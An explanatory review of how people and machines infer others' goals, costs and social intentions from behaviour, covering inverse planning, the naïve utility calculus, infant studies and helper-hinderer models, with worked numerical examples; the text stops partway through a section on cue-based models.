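# How people work with unfamiliar teammates and infer their goals from what they do

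## Working with someone whose goals you do not know

Goal inference is the ability to work out what someone wants from what they do. Whenever people cooperate with someone they have just met, they watch what the other person does, guess what that person wants, and adapt their own work to the guess. Cognitive scientists model how people make these guesses and compare the models with people's actual judgments and choices. Artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed the idea both to build machines that can join a team of strangers and to estimate, from a record of teamwork, what each member cared about.

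Suppose two strangers, Dana and Luis, have to search a damaged building and carry out anyone they find. One person can search a room, but carrying a victim takes both of them together. Neither knows whether the other would rather keep searching or help the people already found, and they have had no time to agree on a plan. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) simulated a similar task in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*. A Medic and an Explorer move around a grid of locations, the Medic prepares victims for moving, and an evacuation succeeds only if both agents are there and act together.

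Now suppose that Luis finds someone and calls out, and Dana, three rooms away, goes on searching.

### What Luis does not know about Dana

Luis can explain this in several ways. Dana may care more about finding new victims than about moving the ones already found. She may not have heard him, or may believe that another crew has taken over. Or she may have a bad shoulder and be unable to lift anybody. Her goals, beliefs and abilities are separate unknowns, and Luis will waste time if he mistakes one for another. For example, calling louder helps if she did not hear him, but not if she has a bad shoulder.

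Explaining Dana's behaviour by what she wants or believes requires theory of mind, which the review *At the heart of human communication* defines as the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Luis uses it when he thinks "she must believe he's already out". The term comes from Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Some researchers prefer "mindreading" or "folk psychology", which have slightly different emphases.

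A person's wants and beliefs are hard to infer separately because actions depend on both. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the far side of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The natural reading is that he was hoping for a third truck, which sells Mexican food, and wrongly thought it might be parked there. An observer who considered only the trucks in view would misjudge which one he wanted most.

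A partner's abilities also make their goals harder to infer. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose human partner leaves it a bulky object to carry. The partner may have a strategy or may be unable to lift the object, and the robot needs to know which before it can divide up the next job. The paper also notes that the preferences researchers learn from one task mostly apply only to that task, whereas an inability to lift persists from chore to chore.

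How much of this someone can find out depends on their role. Luis is a participant. He has to act before he has all the evidence, and what he does changes what Dana does next, but he can run small tests, such as calling a second time. Someone who watches the pair through a security camera is an observer, who can take time over the judgement but can't test it. A researcher who gets the recording a month later and fits a model to it is an analyst, who can replay every step, perhaps across dozens of such recordings. Unlike the food-truck observer, the analyst has to explain choices that depended on what Dana thought Luis wanted, and her opinion of him presumably shifted as the search went on. To estimate what Dana cared about, the analyst also has to reconstruct what she was guessing about Luis, and when.

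### One task, different priorities

Dana and Luis both want the victims out, but teammates who agree on a task can still want different things. Computer scientists study this problem as ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with teammates without having trained with them or agreed on a plan beforehand. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005, and Stone and colleagues formally defined it in 2010. The standard example is a drop-in soccer match where some or all of the people on a side are strangers.

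In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list the assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork. The newcomer has had no chance to coordinate with the teammates in advance and cannot dictate how they behave. Everyone shares a common objective, but individuals may also have their own objectives that do not conflict with it. For example, a forward whose contract pays for goals and a midfielder whose contract pays for assists both want to win. When the forward dribbles ahead instead of passing, a teammate may think this is selfish, although the forward may just have seen a chance to score. Some researchers study the case in which all teammates have identical rewards, which they call zero-shot coordination. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork.

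*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) explains how far two people's goals must overlap for cooperation to be worthwhile. It defines a goal as a set of events that count as achieving it, together with a number for how much achieving it is worth. The goal "collect apples", for example, covers every step in which someone next to an apple tries to pick it up and succeeds. Two people may both be collecting fruit while one gets nothing from oranges and the other nothing from apples. In this account, a goal is worth pursuing if you benefit from achieving it and either you can achieve it alone or at least one teammate wants it too.

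Dana can search the building alone, so if she values searching, it is worthwhile regardless of what Luis wants. Waiting beside a victim makes sense only if Luis also cares about carrying people out, because otherwise he will never come. Whether she should cooperate therefore depends on what Luis cares about, which she cannot see.

### Putting wants into numbers

You cannot tell from a list of Dana's goals what she will do when two of them conflict. Researchers therefore use a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much the agent values it. Wu and colleagues wrote one for each of their simulated rescuers. The Medic's puts a weight of 0.63 on evacuating a victim who is ready, 0.19 on preparing a victim and 0.06 on searching. The Explorer's puts 0.50 on evacuating, 0.25 on searching and 0.25 on getting to a teammate who calls for help. Both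 give evacuation the most weight. When no victim is ready to be moved, the Medic puts preparing a known victim well ahead of looking for a new one, while the Explorer goes looking unless a teammate is calling.

A policy, by contrast, is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes, or how likely each action is, in each situation. "If someone calls, go to them; otherwise open the nearest closed door" is a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) distinguishes the reward function, which specifies what an agent should want, from the policy, which is the rule by which it decides what to do. Someone who has memorised Dana's policy can predict what she will do in this building. But if she is given a wheeled stretcher that lets one person move a victim, the memorised policy doesn't cover the new situation, while a good estimate of her rewards still gives a prediction. Wu and colleagues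 prefer to estimate rewards for much the same reason.

Rewards and policies need a world to operate in, and the usual description of one is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- the states, or situations that can arise (where Dana and Luis are, which rooms they have searched, which victims are ready);
- the actions open to the agent;
- the transitions, which give the probability of each next state after an action;
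- the rewards;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward k steps away count for only γ to the power k of its full value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting by γ amounts to assuming the task has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, which is plausible in a damaged building.

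In this description, the rewards represent what Dana wants, and the transitions represent what she can do. In the model that Tisnikar and colleagues use, if an agent tries an action without the ability it needs, the state does not change. The basic version does not represent what Dana believes, because it assumes that the agent sees the true state. Baker and colleagues therefore use an extended version, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them as it looks around.

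### From an action to a guess about the person

Nobody acts perfectly on their preferences, so a model that allowed only the best action would collapse at Dana's first slip. The common remedy is the softmax choice rule, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here "value" means the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. The choice is random at β = 0, and the best action becomes nearly certain as β grows. The probability of each choice depends on the gap between the options' values. In Murphy's figures, which are equivalent to β = 1, an agent choosing between actions worth 4.9 and 5.1 takes the better one 55% of the time, and with actions worth 4 and 6 it does so 88% of the time.

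Suppose Dana has γ = 0.9 and β = 1. She is three steps from Luis and his victim and one step from an unsearched room, and only the next reward counts. Luis considers two reward profiles, which are ready-made reward functions he can use as hypotheses about her. If she prefers helping, carrying someone out is worth 3 to her and searching a room is worth 1. If she prefers searching, carrying someone out is worth 1 and searching a room is worth 3.

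| Reward profile | Value of going to Luis | Value of searching | Chance she goes to Luis | Chance she searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers helping | 2.19 | 0.90 | 78% | 22% |
| Prefers searching | 0.73 | 2.70 | 12% | 88% |

The table gives the probability of each action given what Dana wants, but Luis needs to infer what she wants from what she does. He can do this with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose Luis starts out thinking Dana is as likely to prefer helping as not. If she comes to help, the updated probability that she prefers helping, called the posterior, is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.12), or about 87%. If she comes a second time in the same circumstances, it rises to about 98%.

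These numbers depend heavily on β. With β = 3, one trip down the corridor would bring Luis's confidence to 99.7%, because a reliable chooser who preferred searching would almost never make that trip. With β = 0, he would learn nothing from it. Baker and colleagues treat β as unknown and choose the value that best fits people's judgements of the agent, so in their model β describes how reliably observers think the agent chooses.

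In the actual story, Dana kept searching. By the same arithmetic, Luis should now be 80% sure that she prefers searching. But Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses he includes, and he left out the possibility that she prefers helping but did not hear the call. In that case, she would almost certainly keep searching. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the same observation makes the probability that she prefers searching about 42%. Luis mistook her not knowing about the call for a preference, and further calculation with only the original two hypotheses would not have corrected him.

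This kind of reasoning also connects the psychology to the estimation of rewards. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people, from a young age, assume that others choose what brings them the most reward relative to its cost. Using this assumption to infer goals is called inverse planning. Its counterpart in computer science, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates a reward function from recorded behaviour. In an example from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* that would illustrate either method, a colleague who walks three blocks to a café when the office has a free coffee machine probably cares a good deal about coffee.

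### When both are choosing at once

Dana's best action depends on what Luis does, which he has so far ignored when guessing about her. Suppose there is one victim in the east wing and one in the west, both ready to move, and each rescuer must pick a wing without hearing from the other. They save one victim if they pick the same wing and nobody if they split up. "Both go east" and "both go west" are each a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own. If Luis is going east, for example, Dana would only lose by going west.

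Game theorists and computer scientists often use equilibria to describe what sensible agents will do together. This fits strangers badly, though it may be reasonable for partners who know each other well. The two equilibria in the example are equally good, and Dana cannot tell from the definition which one Luis has in mind. Finding the equilibria also requires knowing what every player values. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to much of the earlier work in multiagent inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a separate reward function for each member of a group. Many of these methods assume that teammates knew one another's rewards from the start, which Dana and Luis did not. Wu and colleagues instead model each teammate as someone who assigns probabilities to a few reward profiles for the other, revises them after every action, and chooses the best response to the partner as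 currently understood.

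## How an observer infers goals, costs and preferences from actions

Most experiments on goal inference make people observers, who watch someone move about and then judge what that person is after.

### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning turns the observer's problem into a calculation with four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each a starting probability.
2. Plan for each goal, by working out how good every available action would be for someone who had it.
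3. Score the observed actions with the softmax rule, which turns those values into the probability of each action under each goal.
4. Update by Bayes' rule, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The whole procedure fits in one line:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × product of P(action | state, goal) over the observed actions

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer can multiply the terms because the imagined planner chooses each action based only on the current situation and the goal. Once she knows both, earlier actions don't help her predict the next one.

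Suppose a cook stands in a narrow kitchen with a tomato three steps to her left and a lettuce three steps to her right. She can move only left or right, and each step has a cost of 1. The observer doesn't know which one she wants, so each goal starts with a probability of 0.50.

If the cook wants the tomato and steps left, the whole trip will cost her 3. If she steps right first, it will cost 5, because she then has to walk four steps back. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives the step left a probability of exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.88, and the step right the remaining 0.12. If she wants the lettuce, the two figures swap. So when she steps left, the observer's belief in "tomato" becomes

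0.50 × 0.88 / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second step left brings in the same two probabilities again and takes the belief to 0.98. With β = 0.5, the observer moves more slowly:

| Steps left so far | Belief in "tomato", β = 0.5 | Belief in "tomato", β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

As with Luis and Dana, β sets how much each step changes the observer's belief. Each step to the left multiplies the odds that the cook wants the tomato by exp(2β), which is about 7.4 when β = 1 and 2.7 when β = 0.5. The table shows 0.88 twice because two steps by a careless cook are as strong evidence as one step by a careful cook. The drawback of a high β is that the observer can explain a wrong turn only as a very unlikely slip.

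The starting probabilities matter too. If the observer knows that the cook is making a green salad and gives the tomato a starting probability of only 0.20, the first step left (at β = 1) raises it to 0.65. A step is evidence only if it is more likely under one goal than another. If the tomato and the lettuce were on the same shelf, the observer would learn nothing about which one the cook wanted from watching the cook set off.

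The observer can use the same numbers to predict what the cook will do next. After one step left, the chance of another is the average of its chances under the two goals, weighted by how likely each goal now is, which gives 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

Suppose the cook takes two steps left and then two steps right. The evidence cancels exactly, so the formula gives 50/50 again, whatever β is. Most people would say the cook has changed her mind and now wants the lettuce. The formula can't produce that answer as long as step 1 lists only goals that stay fixed.

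### Testing the calculation against people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked whether people's judgements follow this calculation and, if so, what kinds of goal they have on their list. They compared three versions of inverse planning:

- The fixed-goal model assumes that the agent pursues one place until it gets there. It has to treat any detour as noise.
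- The subgoal model allows the agent to visit some other place on the way, like someone who stops at the post office before going home.
- The changing-goal model gives the agent some chance of switching goals after each action.

They also tested a simple heuristic, the heading rule, under which the agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards. This is the changing-goal model with switching set to its maximum, so that earlier steps carry no information.

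When the cook doubles back, the observer changes her mind faster under the changing-goal model than under the fixed-goal model. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) gives a form of the changing-goal model in which the observer shifts a little probability from each goal to the others before she updates her beliefs on the next action. With β = 1 and a 10% chance of switching goals, the probability she gives to "tomato" is 0.97 after two steps left, 0.49 after one step back and 0.11 after the second. Under the fixed-goal model, the probabilities after the same steps are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50.

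In the 2009 experiments, participants watched a small circle, described as an intelligent alien filmed by scientists, travel through a maze 17 squares wide. In the first two experiments, the maze had three places marked A, B and C, and a wall in the way that was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. In the models, a straight step or standing still had a cost of 1 and a diagonal step had a cost of √2, so a sensible alien took the shortest route.

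The gap tested whether people consider routes the alien did not take. Walking around a solid wall is consistent with heading to A or B, because the shortest path to either goes around it. If a gap in the wall offers a shortcut to B, the same walk is evidence against B, because an alien heading there would have gone through the gap. Participants did rate B lower when there was a gap.

The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to set its parameters, so that the more complex models would not score higher merely because they were more flexible.

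| What people judged | Participants | Fixed goal | Subgoal | Changing goal | Heading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alien's goal at the moment the film paused | 16 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The goal it had had at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| The route it would take from a new starting place | 23 | −0.03 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The first row supports inverse planning less strongly than it appears to. Over the 99 clips, the changing-goal model beat the heading rule, which uses only the last step, by just 0.01, although the difference was statistically significant. In most clips the alien walks fairly directly to one place, and any reasonable method gets those right.

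The models make different predictions in a small set of clips. In these, an alien has gone around a wall with a gap in it, which suggests that its goal is A, but its latest step fits A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heading rule rated them about equally likely. One step later, some of these aliens turned plainly towards B. Participants switched to B immediately, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier steps. Only the changing-goal model matched participants both times. Its success does not depend on finely tuned parameters. In the 2007 analysis of a near-identical experiment, its correlation with participants' judgments stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 at every setting tried, while the fixed-goal model's never rose above 0.83.

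In the second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the path before they judged what the alien "had in mind" at a marked point along it. Their answers differed from point to point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models fit much worse than before because they assign one final goal to the entire path and so predict the same answer at every point. People also seem to have assumed a more erratic alien, since the best-fitting β for the changing-goal model fell from 2.0 to 0.5 and its switching parameter rose from 0.25 to 0.65. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they said the scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

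The subgoal model outperformed the fixed-goal and changing-goal models in the third experiment. Participants watched an alien make up to four trips to the same marked place, then chose between two routes it might take from a new starting point, one direct and one passing through a particular square. They expected the indirect route if the alien had repeatedly detoured through that square, and they were more confident if the detours were long or the trips had begun in different places. If a wall explained why the alien had passed through the square, they expected the direct route. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model attributed each detour to a passing change of goal, so it predicted more detours, but in no particular place.

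To avoid having to pick a different model for each experiment after seeing the ratings, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the aliens' paths, without using the ratings. In all three experiments, the model that best explained the paths also best fit the participants' ratings. This suggests that people use the behaviour they see to infer both what kind of goal an agent has and which specific goal it is.

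The participants were small groups from one university, and averaging their ratings hides how any one person reasoned. The instructions also told them that the circles were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, that letters marked the goals. Outside the laboratory, observers have to decide for themselves whether something is intelligent and what its possible goals are.

The results also don't show how people infer goals. An observer might assume that people act rationally and use that theory to work out their goals from their actions, or she might imagine herself in the maze and ask which goal would have made her walk that way. Both methods would produce similar ratings. Baker and colleagues proposed distinguishing them by measuring how observers themselves plan and checking whether those habits predict how they interpret other people's actions.

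### How much someone wants a thing

Knowing that the cook is heading for the tomato does not tell you how much she wants it. The naïve utility calculus of Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues adds this by separating two quantities that a goal lumps together:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of getting it

On this account, people also expect others to do nothing if every plan's costs exceed its rewards. An observer who knows the costs can then put bounds on the rewards.

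Suppose the cook walks five steps to fetch basil, passing some parsley that was only one step away. If each step subtracts 1 from her reward and she never makes mistakes, the reward of basil minus 5 must be greater than the reward of parsley minus 1, so basil is worth over 4 more to her than parsley. Had she taken the parsley instead, the observer would know only that basil is worth less than 4 more. She could still prefer basil by 3, so taking the nearest thing is weak evidence of liking it.

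With refusals, by contrast, an observer learns more when the action would have taken less effort. If the cook won't take even one step for the parsley, she can hardly want it at all, but she may still like it a good deal and not be willing to walk fifty steps for it.

The full model again uses the softmax rule, so the bounds are soft. With β = 1, a cook who valued the two herbs equally would still walk to the basil about 2% of the time. If basil were worth 4 more, she would be equally likely to choose either herb, and if it were worth 6 more, she would choose basil 88% of the time.

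The costs may be unknown as well, because five steps are harder for some people than for others. The observer then has to infer costs and rewards together:

P(costs, rewards | actions) ∝ P(actions | costs, rewards) × P(costs, rewards)

In one task, an agent crosses a landscape with two kinds of terrain and can pick up either of two packages on the way. The model estimates from a single path which terrain is easier to cross and which package is worth less. Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum (2015) found that the model matched adults' judgements in such scenarios better than simple goal inference did.

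Children make both kinds of inference by the age of five or six. In *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015) tested 96 children in four experiments. In one, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each food once, the children said it preferred crackers, the food it took when distance did not matter.

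Another experiment tested the reverse inference, from preferences and choices to ability. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and a second liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but something must have kept the first from its favourite, while the second had no reason to climb.

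People also have to guess how much they will like something before they choose it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets that each picked a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruits before. A stranger's first choice in a new situation may show only what they expected to like.

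The calculus does not always give a unique answer. Someone who walks a long way may want something at the destination, or may enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for other explanations only if this assumption doesn't explain the behaviour. An analyst who estimates rewards from recorded behaviour faces the same ambiguity and needs similar assumptions.

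### What ten-month-olds expect

If people learned this reasoning through years of making choices and talking about them, infants should not have it. Earlier studies had shown only part of it in infants. For example, after infants repeatedly watch an agent hop over a barrier and the barrier is removed, they look longer if the agent keeps hopping than if it moves in a straight line. This suggests that they expect efficient movement, but not that they infer what someone values from how much effort that person makes.

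In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested the second idea by showing cartoon shapes to 80 babies. A circle could approach either of two other characters, say a square and a triangle. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back at a high one. The circle therefore reached the two characters equally often and turned back from them equally often, and all the jumps took the same time.

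The medium barrier reveals the circle's preference. Under the naïve utility calculus, the triangle must be worth more to the circle than the effort of that jump, and the square must be worth less. The babies then saw the circle go to one of the two characters from midway between them on flat ground. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so if they had worked out the preference, they should have looked longer when the circle chose the square.

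| What made the approach costly | Infants | Looking time, less valued character chosen | Looking time, more valued character chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a trench | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |
| All three experiments | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s |

Liu and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment because effort usually varies with something easier to see. A higher barrier requires a longer and faster jump, so the babies might have been tracking distance or speed. The ramps controlled for both, but the circle still had to go higher for the character it valued more, as it did with the barriers. With the trenches, all the jumps were equally high. The babies' expectations were the same in all three versions. Of the computational models that Liu and colleagues compared, only the one with general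 quantities for cost and reward accounted for all three experiments and earlier findings on infants.

Each experiment alone is modest evidence, because the p-values were 0.019, 0.015 and 0.018, the last two from one-tailed tests, and babies' looking times vary a lot. The researchers had not specified in advance which event the babies would look at longer in the barrier experiment, but they did so for the ramps, and they preregistered the trench experiment. The effect kept its direction in those two experiments, which strengthens the evidence considerably, and the pooled result (p < 0.001) is much harder to attribute to chance. The babies showed only a ranking of two characters, which is much less than knowing that basil is worth four steps more than parsley.

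Danger, like effort, can be a cost. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months films of an agent that jumped over trenches of different depths and never fell in. The infants looked longer when the agent chose the more dangerous jump although a safer one was available. They also took its willingness to cross a deeper trench as a sign that it valued what was on the other side. So by about their first birthday, infants can take the danger of an action into account even when no harm occurs.

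### People who don't take the shortest path

One objection is that people are not efficient. They fidget, limp, wander while they think, and walk faster when they are angry. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the naïve utility calculus describes what people believe about behaviour, not how behaviour works. People's intuitive physics is also wrong in places, but it is still good enough for everyday life.

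Comparing everyone with the shortest path isn't enough, because an observer who did so would keep inferring goals that people didn't have. The observer would have to find a reason for each loop in a restless colleague's route to the printer, as with the aliens' detours.

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020) proposed in *Beyond rationality* that observers compare a person's movements with how that person usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an individual's quirks of movement and discounted them when interpreting that person's actions. In the second, people explained in their own words why someone had moved as they did. Whether they attributed a superfluous movement to a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that person, not on how efficient the path was objectively.

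Suppose one cook always weaves a little, adding two steps to every trip, while another walks in straight lines. If both take seven steps to a shelf that is five steps away, only the second cook's extra steps need explaining. She may have been avoiding a wet patch or checking the oven.

An observer could also deal with the weaving cook by lowering β, but a low β makes every movement less informative, including the ones that have nothing to do with weaving. If she learns the specific habit instead, she can allow for it and still draw strong conclusions from the cook's other movements. But people who have just met don't know each other's habits yet. Luis cannot tell whether Dana's slow, roundabout route through the building reflects something she wants or simply how she walks, so he has to judge her by how people generally behave until he has seen more of her.

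### Goals that nobody listed

The maze models assume that the agent can see everything that matters, an assumption that Baker and colleagues dropped in the food-truck work. They also assume that the agent is alone, so they can't represent someone who wants to help or hinder somebody else. They leave out the body too, since the agent is a circle with no arms to reach with and no objects to knock over.

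*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) examines how people interpret the actions of an agent with a body. Its 60 participants watched an agent act on an arrangement of coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was trying to build. In other trials they made inferences about its actions. The paper's model, GenEA, correlated with their judgements at 0.88, significantly better than simple heuristics or a standard robotics planner that combines choosing tasks with planning movements. However, the goal trials offered only two answers, like the mazes and most of the other experiments described so far.

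Real observers rarely get a list of hypotheses to choose from. Luis misjudged Dana because he hadn't considered the right one, and he couldn't have fixed that by listing every possibility, since inverse planning requires a separate plan for each candidate. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (2026), Collins, Wong and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for current models of theory of mind, which they think cannot easily explain how people reason about an enormous, shifting set of considerations with limited time and memory. One possibility they favour is that people keep inventing and revising small theories of each other, with just enough detail for the situation.

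Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a model that works somewhat like this and compared it with people. In their task, Block Words, participants guess which of hundreds of possible words someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. The model first uses the letters to propose a few words, based on statistics about which partial results tend to occur together. Seeing E, A and R together might lead it to propose "bear", "pear" and "earth". It then applies inverse planning to those few words, keeps the ones that would explain the moves so far, and repeats the process as the person stacks more blocks.

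This method came close to the accuracy of a full calculation over hundreds of words with a fraction of the computation. It also predicted people's guesses better than either the full calculation or letter statistics alone. When the early letters suggest the wrong word, both people and the model are misled. An observer who weighed every word from the start would have much less reason to make this mistake. People's errors in guessing goals may therefore often come from which goals occur to them, even if they then weigh the evidence sensibly.

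In Block Words, the possible goals come from a dictionary, but many everyday goals have no such list. If Carol is planning a surprise party for Alice and has to choose a restaurant without asking what she likes, Carol has no list of which of Alice's past remarks and choices are relevant. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the source of this example, uses a language model to generate hypotheses and inverse planning to weigh them. On a set of goal-inference questions, GPT-4 alone answered 34.0% correctly, GPT-4 with inverse planning 67.5%, and people 74.0%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores don't show what current systems can do, but they do indicate how much the explicit weighing added to the same language model. The gain was uneven. When the person in the question held a false belief, the combined system answered only 46.6% correctly,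 compared with 76.7% for people.

Robotics researchers have gone further by inferring goals without a fixed list of candidates. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a goal as a short computer program, which can specify subgoals, the order of steps and exact physical constraints, such as the distance between two objects. The robot writes candidate programs and tests each by checking whether a planner with limited rationality would have moved as the demonstrator did when trying to carry it out.

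*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that assigns probabilities to goals expressed in ordinary language. Unlike the observers in the mazes, the robot can ask its human partner what they want when it is unsure. It asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

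## Judging whether one person means to help, hinder or cooperate with another

Much of what people want depends on what someone else wants, whereas the cook and the aliens acted as if nobody else's wishes mattered. For example, a man might hold a door open with his foot so that a colleague carrying a box can get through. An observer can't understand why he is doing this without working out what the colleague is trying to do.

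### A goal about someone else's goal

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), brought such goals into inverse planning by letting one agent's reward depend on another's:

reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of one's own action)

A helper has a positive ρ and gains when the other agent's prospects improve, while a hinderer has a negative ρ and gains when they get worse. The size of ρ measures how much the agent cares about the other's prospects relative to its own effort. With ρ = 2, for example, a helper will take up to two steps to save the other agent one.

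The formula doesn't specify any particular action, so pushing the other agent along, moving an obstacle and standing aside can all count as help, depending on the layout and where that agent is going.

To choose well, the helper needs to model what the other agent wants and will do next. That agent might be modelling the helper in turn, which leads to an infinite regress. Ullman and colleagues avoid this regress by giving only one of the two agents social goals. The other agent wants an object and expects everyone else to move more or less at random. The observer doesn't know either agent's goal at the start, so she has to infer both at once.

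### The same push as help and as hindrance

A toddler, Mia, stands in a hallway with a cat three steps to her left and a ball three steps to her right. Her brother Tom, who knows which one she wants, nudges her one step to the left. The nudge helps her if she wants the cat and gets in her way if she wants the ball. Their father sees the nudge but doesn't know what Mia wants or whether Tom means to help her.

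Suppose a nudge in either direction lowers Tom's utility by 1, doing nothing leaves it unchanged, and each step nearer to her goal raises Mia's by 1. Tom's ρ is 2 if he is helping and −2 if he is hindering. If Mia wants the cat, the nudge to the left is worth 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 to a helpful Tom and −2 × 1 − 1 = −3 to a hindering one. If she wants the ball, the two figures swap. The figures in the table come from the softmax rule with β = 1, with all four combinations equally likely at the start.

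| Mia wants | Tom is | Chance that he nudges her left | Father's belief after the nudge | Father's belief after Mia then steps left herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | helping | 72% | 49% | 86% |
| the cat | hindering | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| the ball | helping | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| the ball | hindering | 72% | 49% | 12% |

After the nudge, the father has almost ruled out two combinations, but he still thinks there is a 50% chance that Tom is helping. He then sees Mia step to the left on her own, and his belief that Tom was helping rises to 87%, even though Tom has done nothing since the nudge. If she had stepped to the right, he would be 87% sure that Tom was hindering.

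### Reading the movement instead

According to a rival account that Blythe, Todd and Miller developed in 1999, people recognise social goals from the way things move. Chasing, for instance, looks like one body closing in on another that keeps moving away. An observer could recognise this pattern quickly, without any theory of what the two bodies want. People need very little information to see intentions in movement. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed adults a short film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described it as a story about characters with intentions.

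Infants seemed to do something similar. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues found that babies preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it back down. Either account can explain that result, since a baby might notice only that the helper pushed the climber the way it was already going. The result now looks doubtful. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports a preregistered replication in 37 laboratories, in which 49.34% of the 567 infants analyzed preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. Infants might still tell helping from hindering without preferring either character, but the 2007 result is no longer good evidence that they can.

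In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested the two accounts on adults with a simpler pair of goals, approaching and avoiding. They reasoned that the same movement can reflect different goals in different places. If a room's only exit is behind the pursuer, for example, someone trying to escape has to run towards the pursuer.

Twenty participants watched 56 short clips of two aliens, shown as a red dot and a green dot, in a maze. For each dot, they chose "approaching", "avoiding" or "can't tell". Some clips showed the dots following the same paths and differed only in where the walls had gaps. The cue models counted any move that shortened the distance to the other dot as approaching and any move that lengthened it as avoiding, so moving the gaps did not change their output.

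Participants changed their answers when the gaps moved, as the inverse planning model predicted. If the red dot had an exit behind it but headed towards the green dot anyway, people were confident that it was approaching. Without that exit, they were unsure, because a dot trying to escape might have gone the same way.

Baker and colleagues don't give an overall correlation, so the support comes from this pattern across mazes. Their cue models also couldn't respond to a gap that the dots didn't use. The experiment therefore shows that relative motion alone can't explain people's judgements, but a richer visual rule, such as "it passed up an exit", might. It also doesn't show how much thinking people attributed to the dots, because two versions of the planning model fitted the judgements about equally well. In the first, each dot treats the other as moving at random, and in the second, each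 dot anticipates the other's moves.

### Telling helpers from hinderers

Ullman and colleagues tested a stronger version of the cue account. Their model used ten measurements, including how far the agents were from each other and from each object, and how those distances were changing. They fitted the model's weights to the participants' own average judgements.

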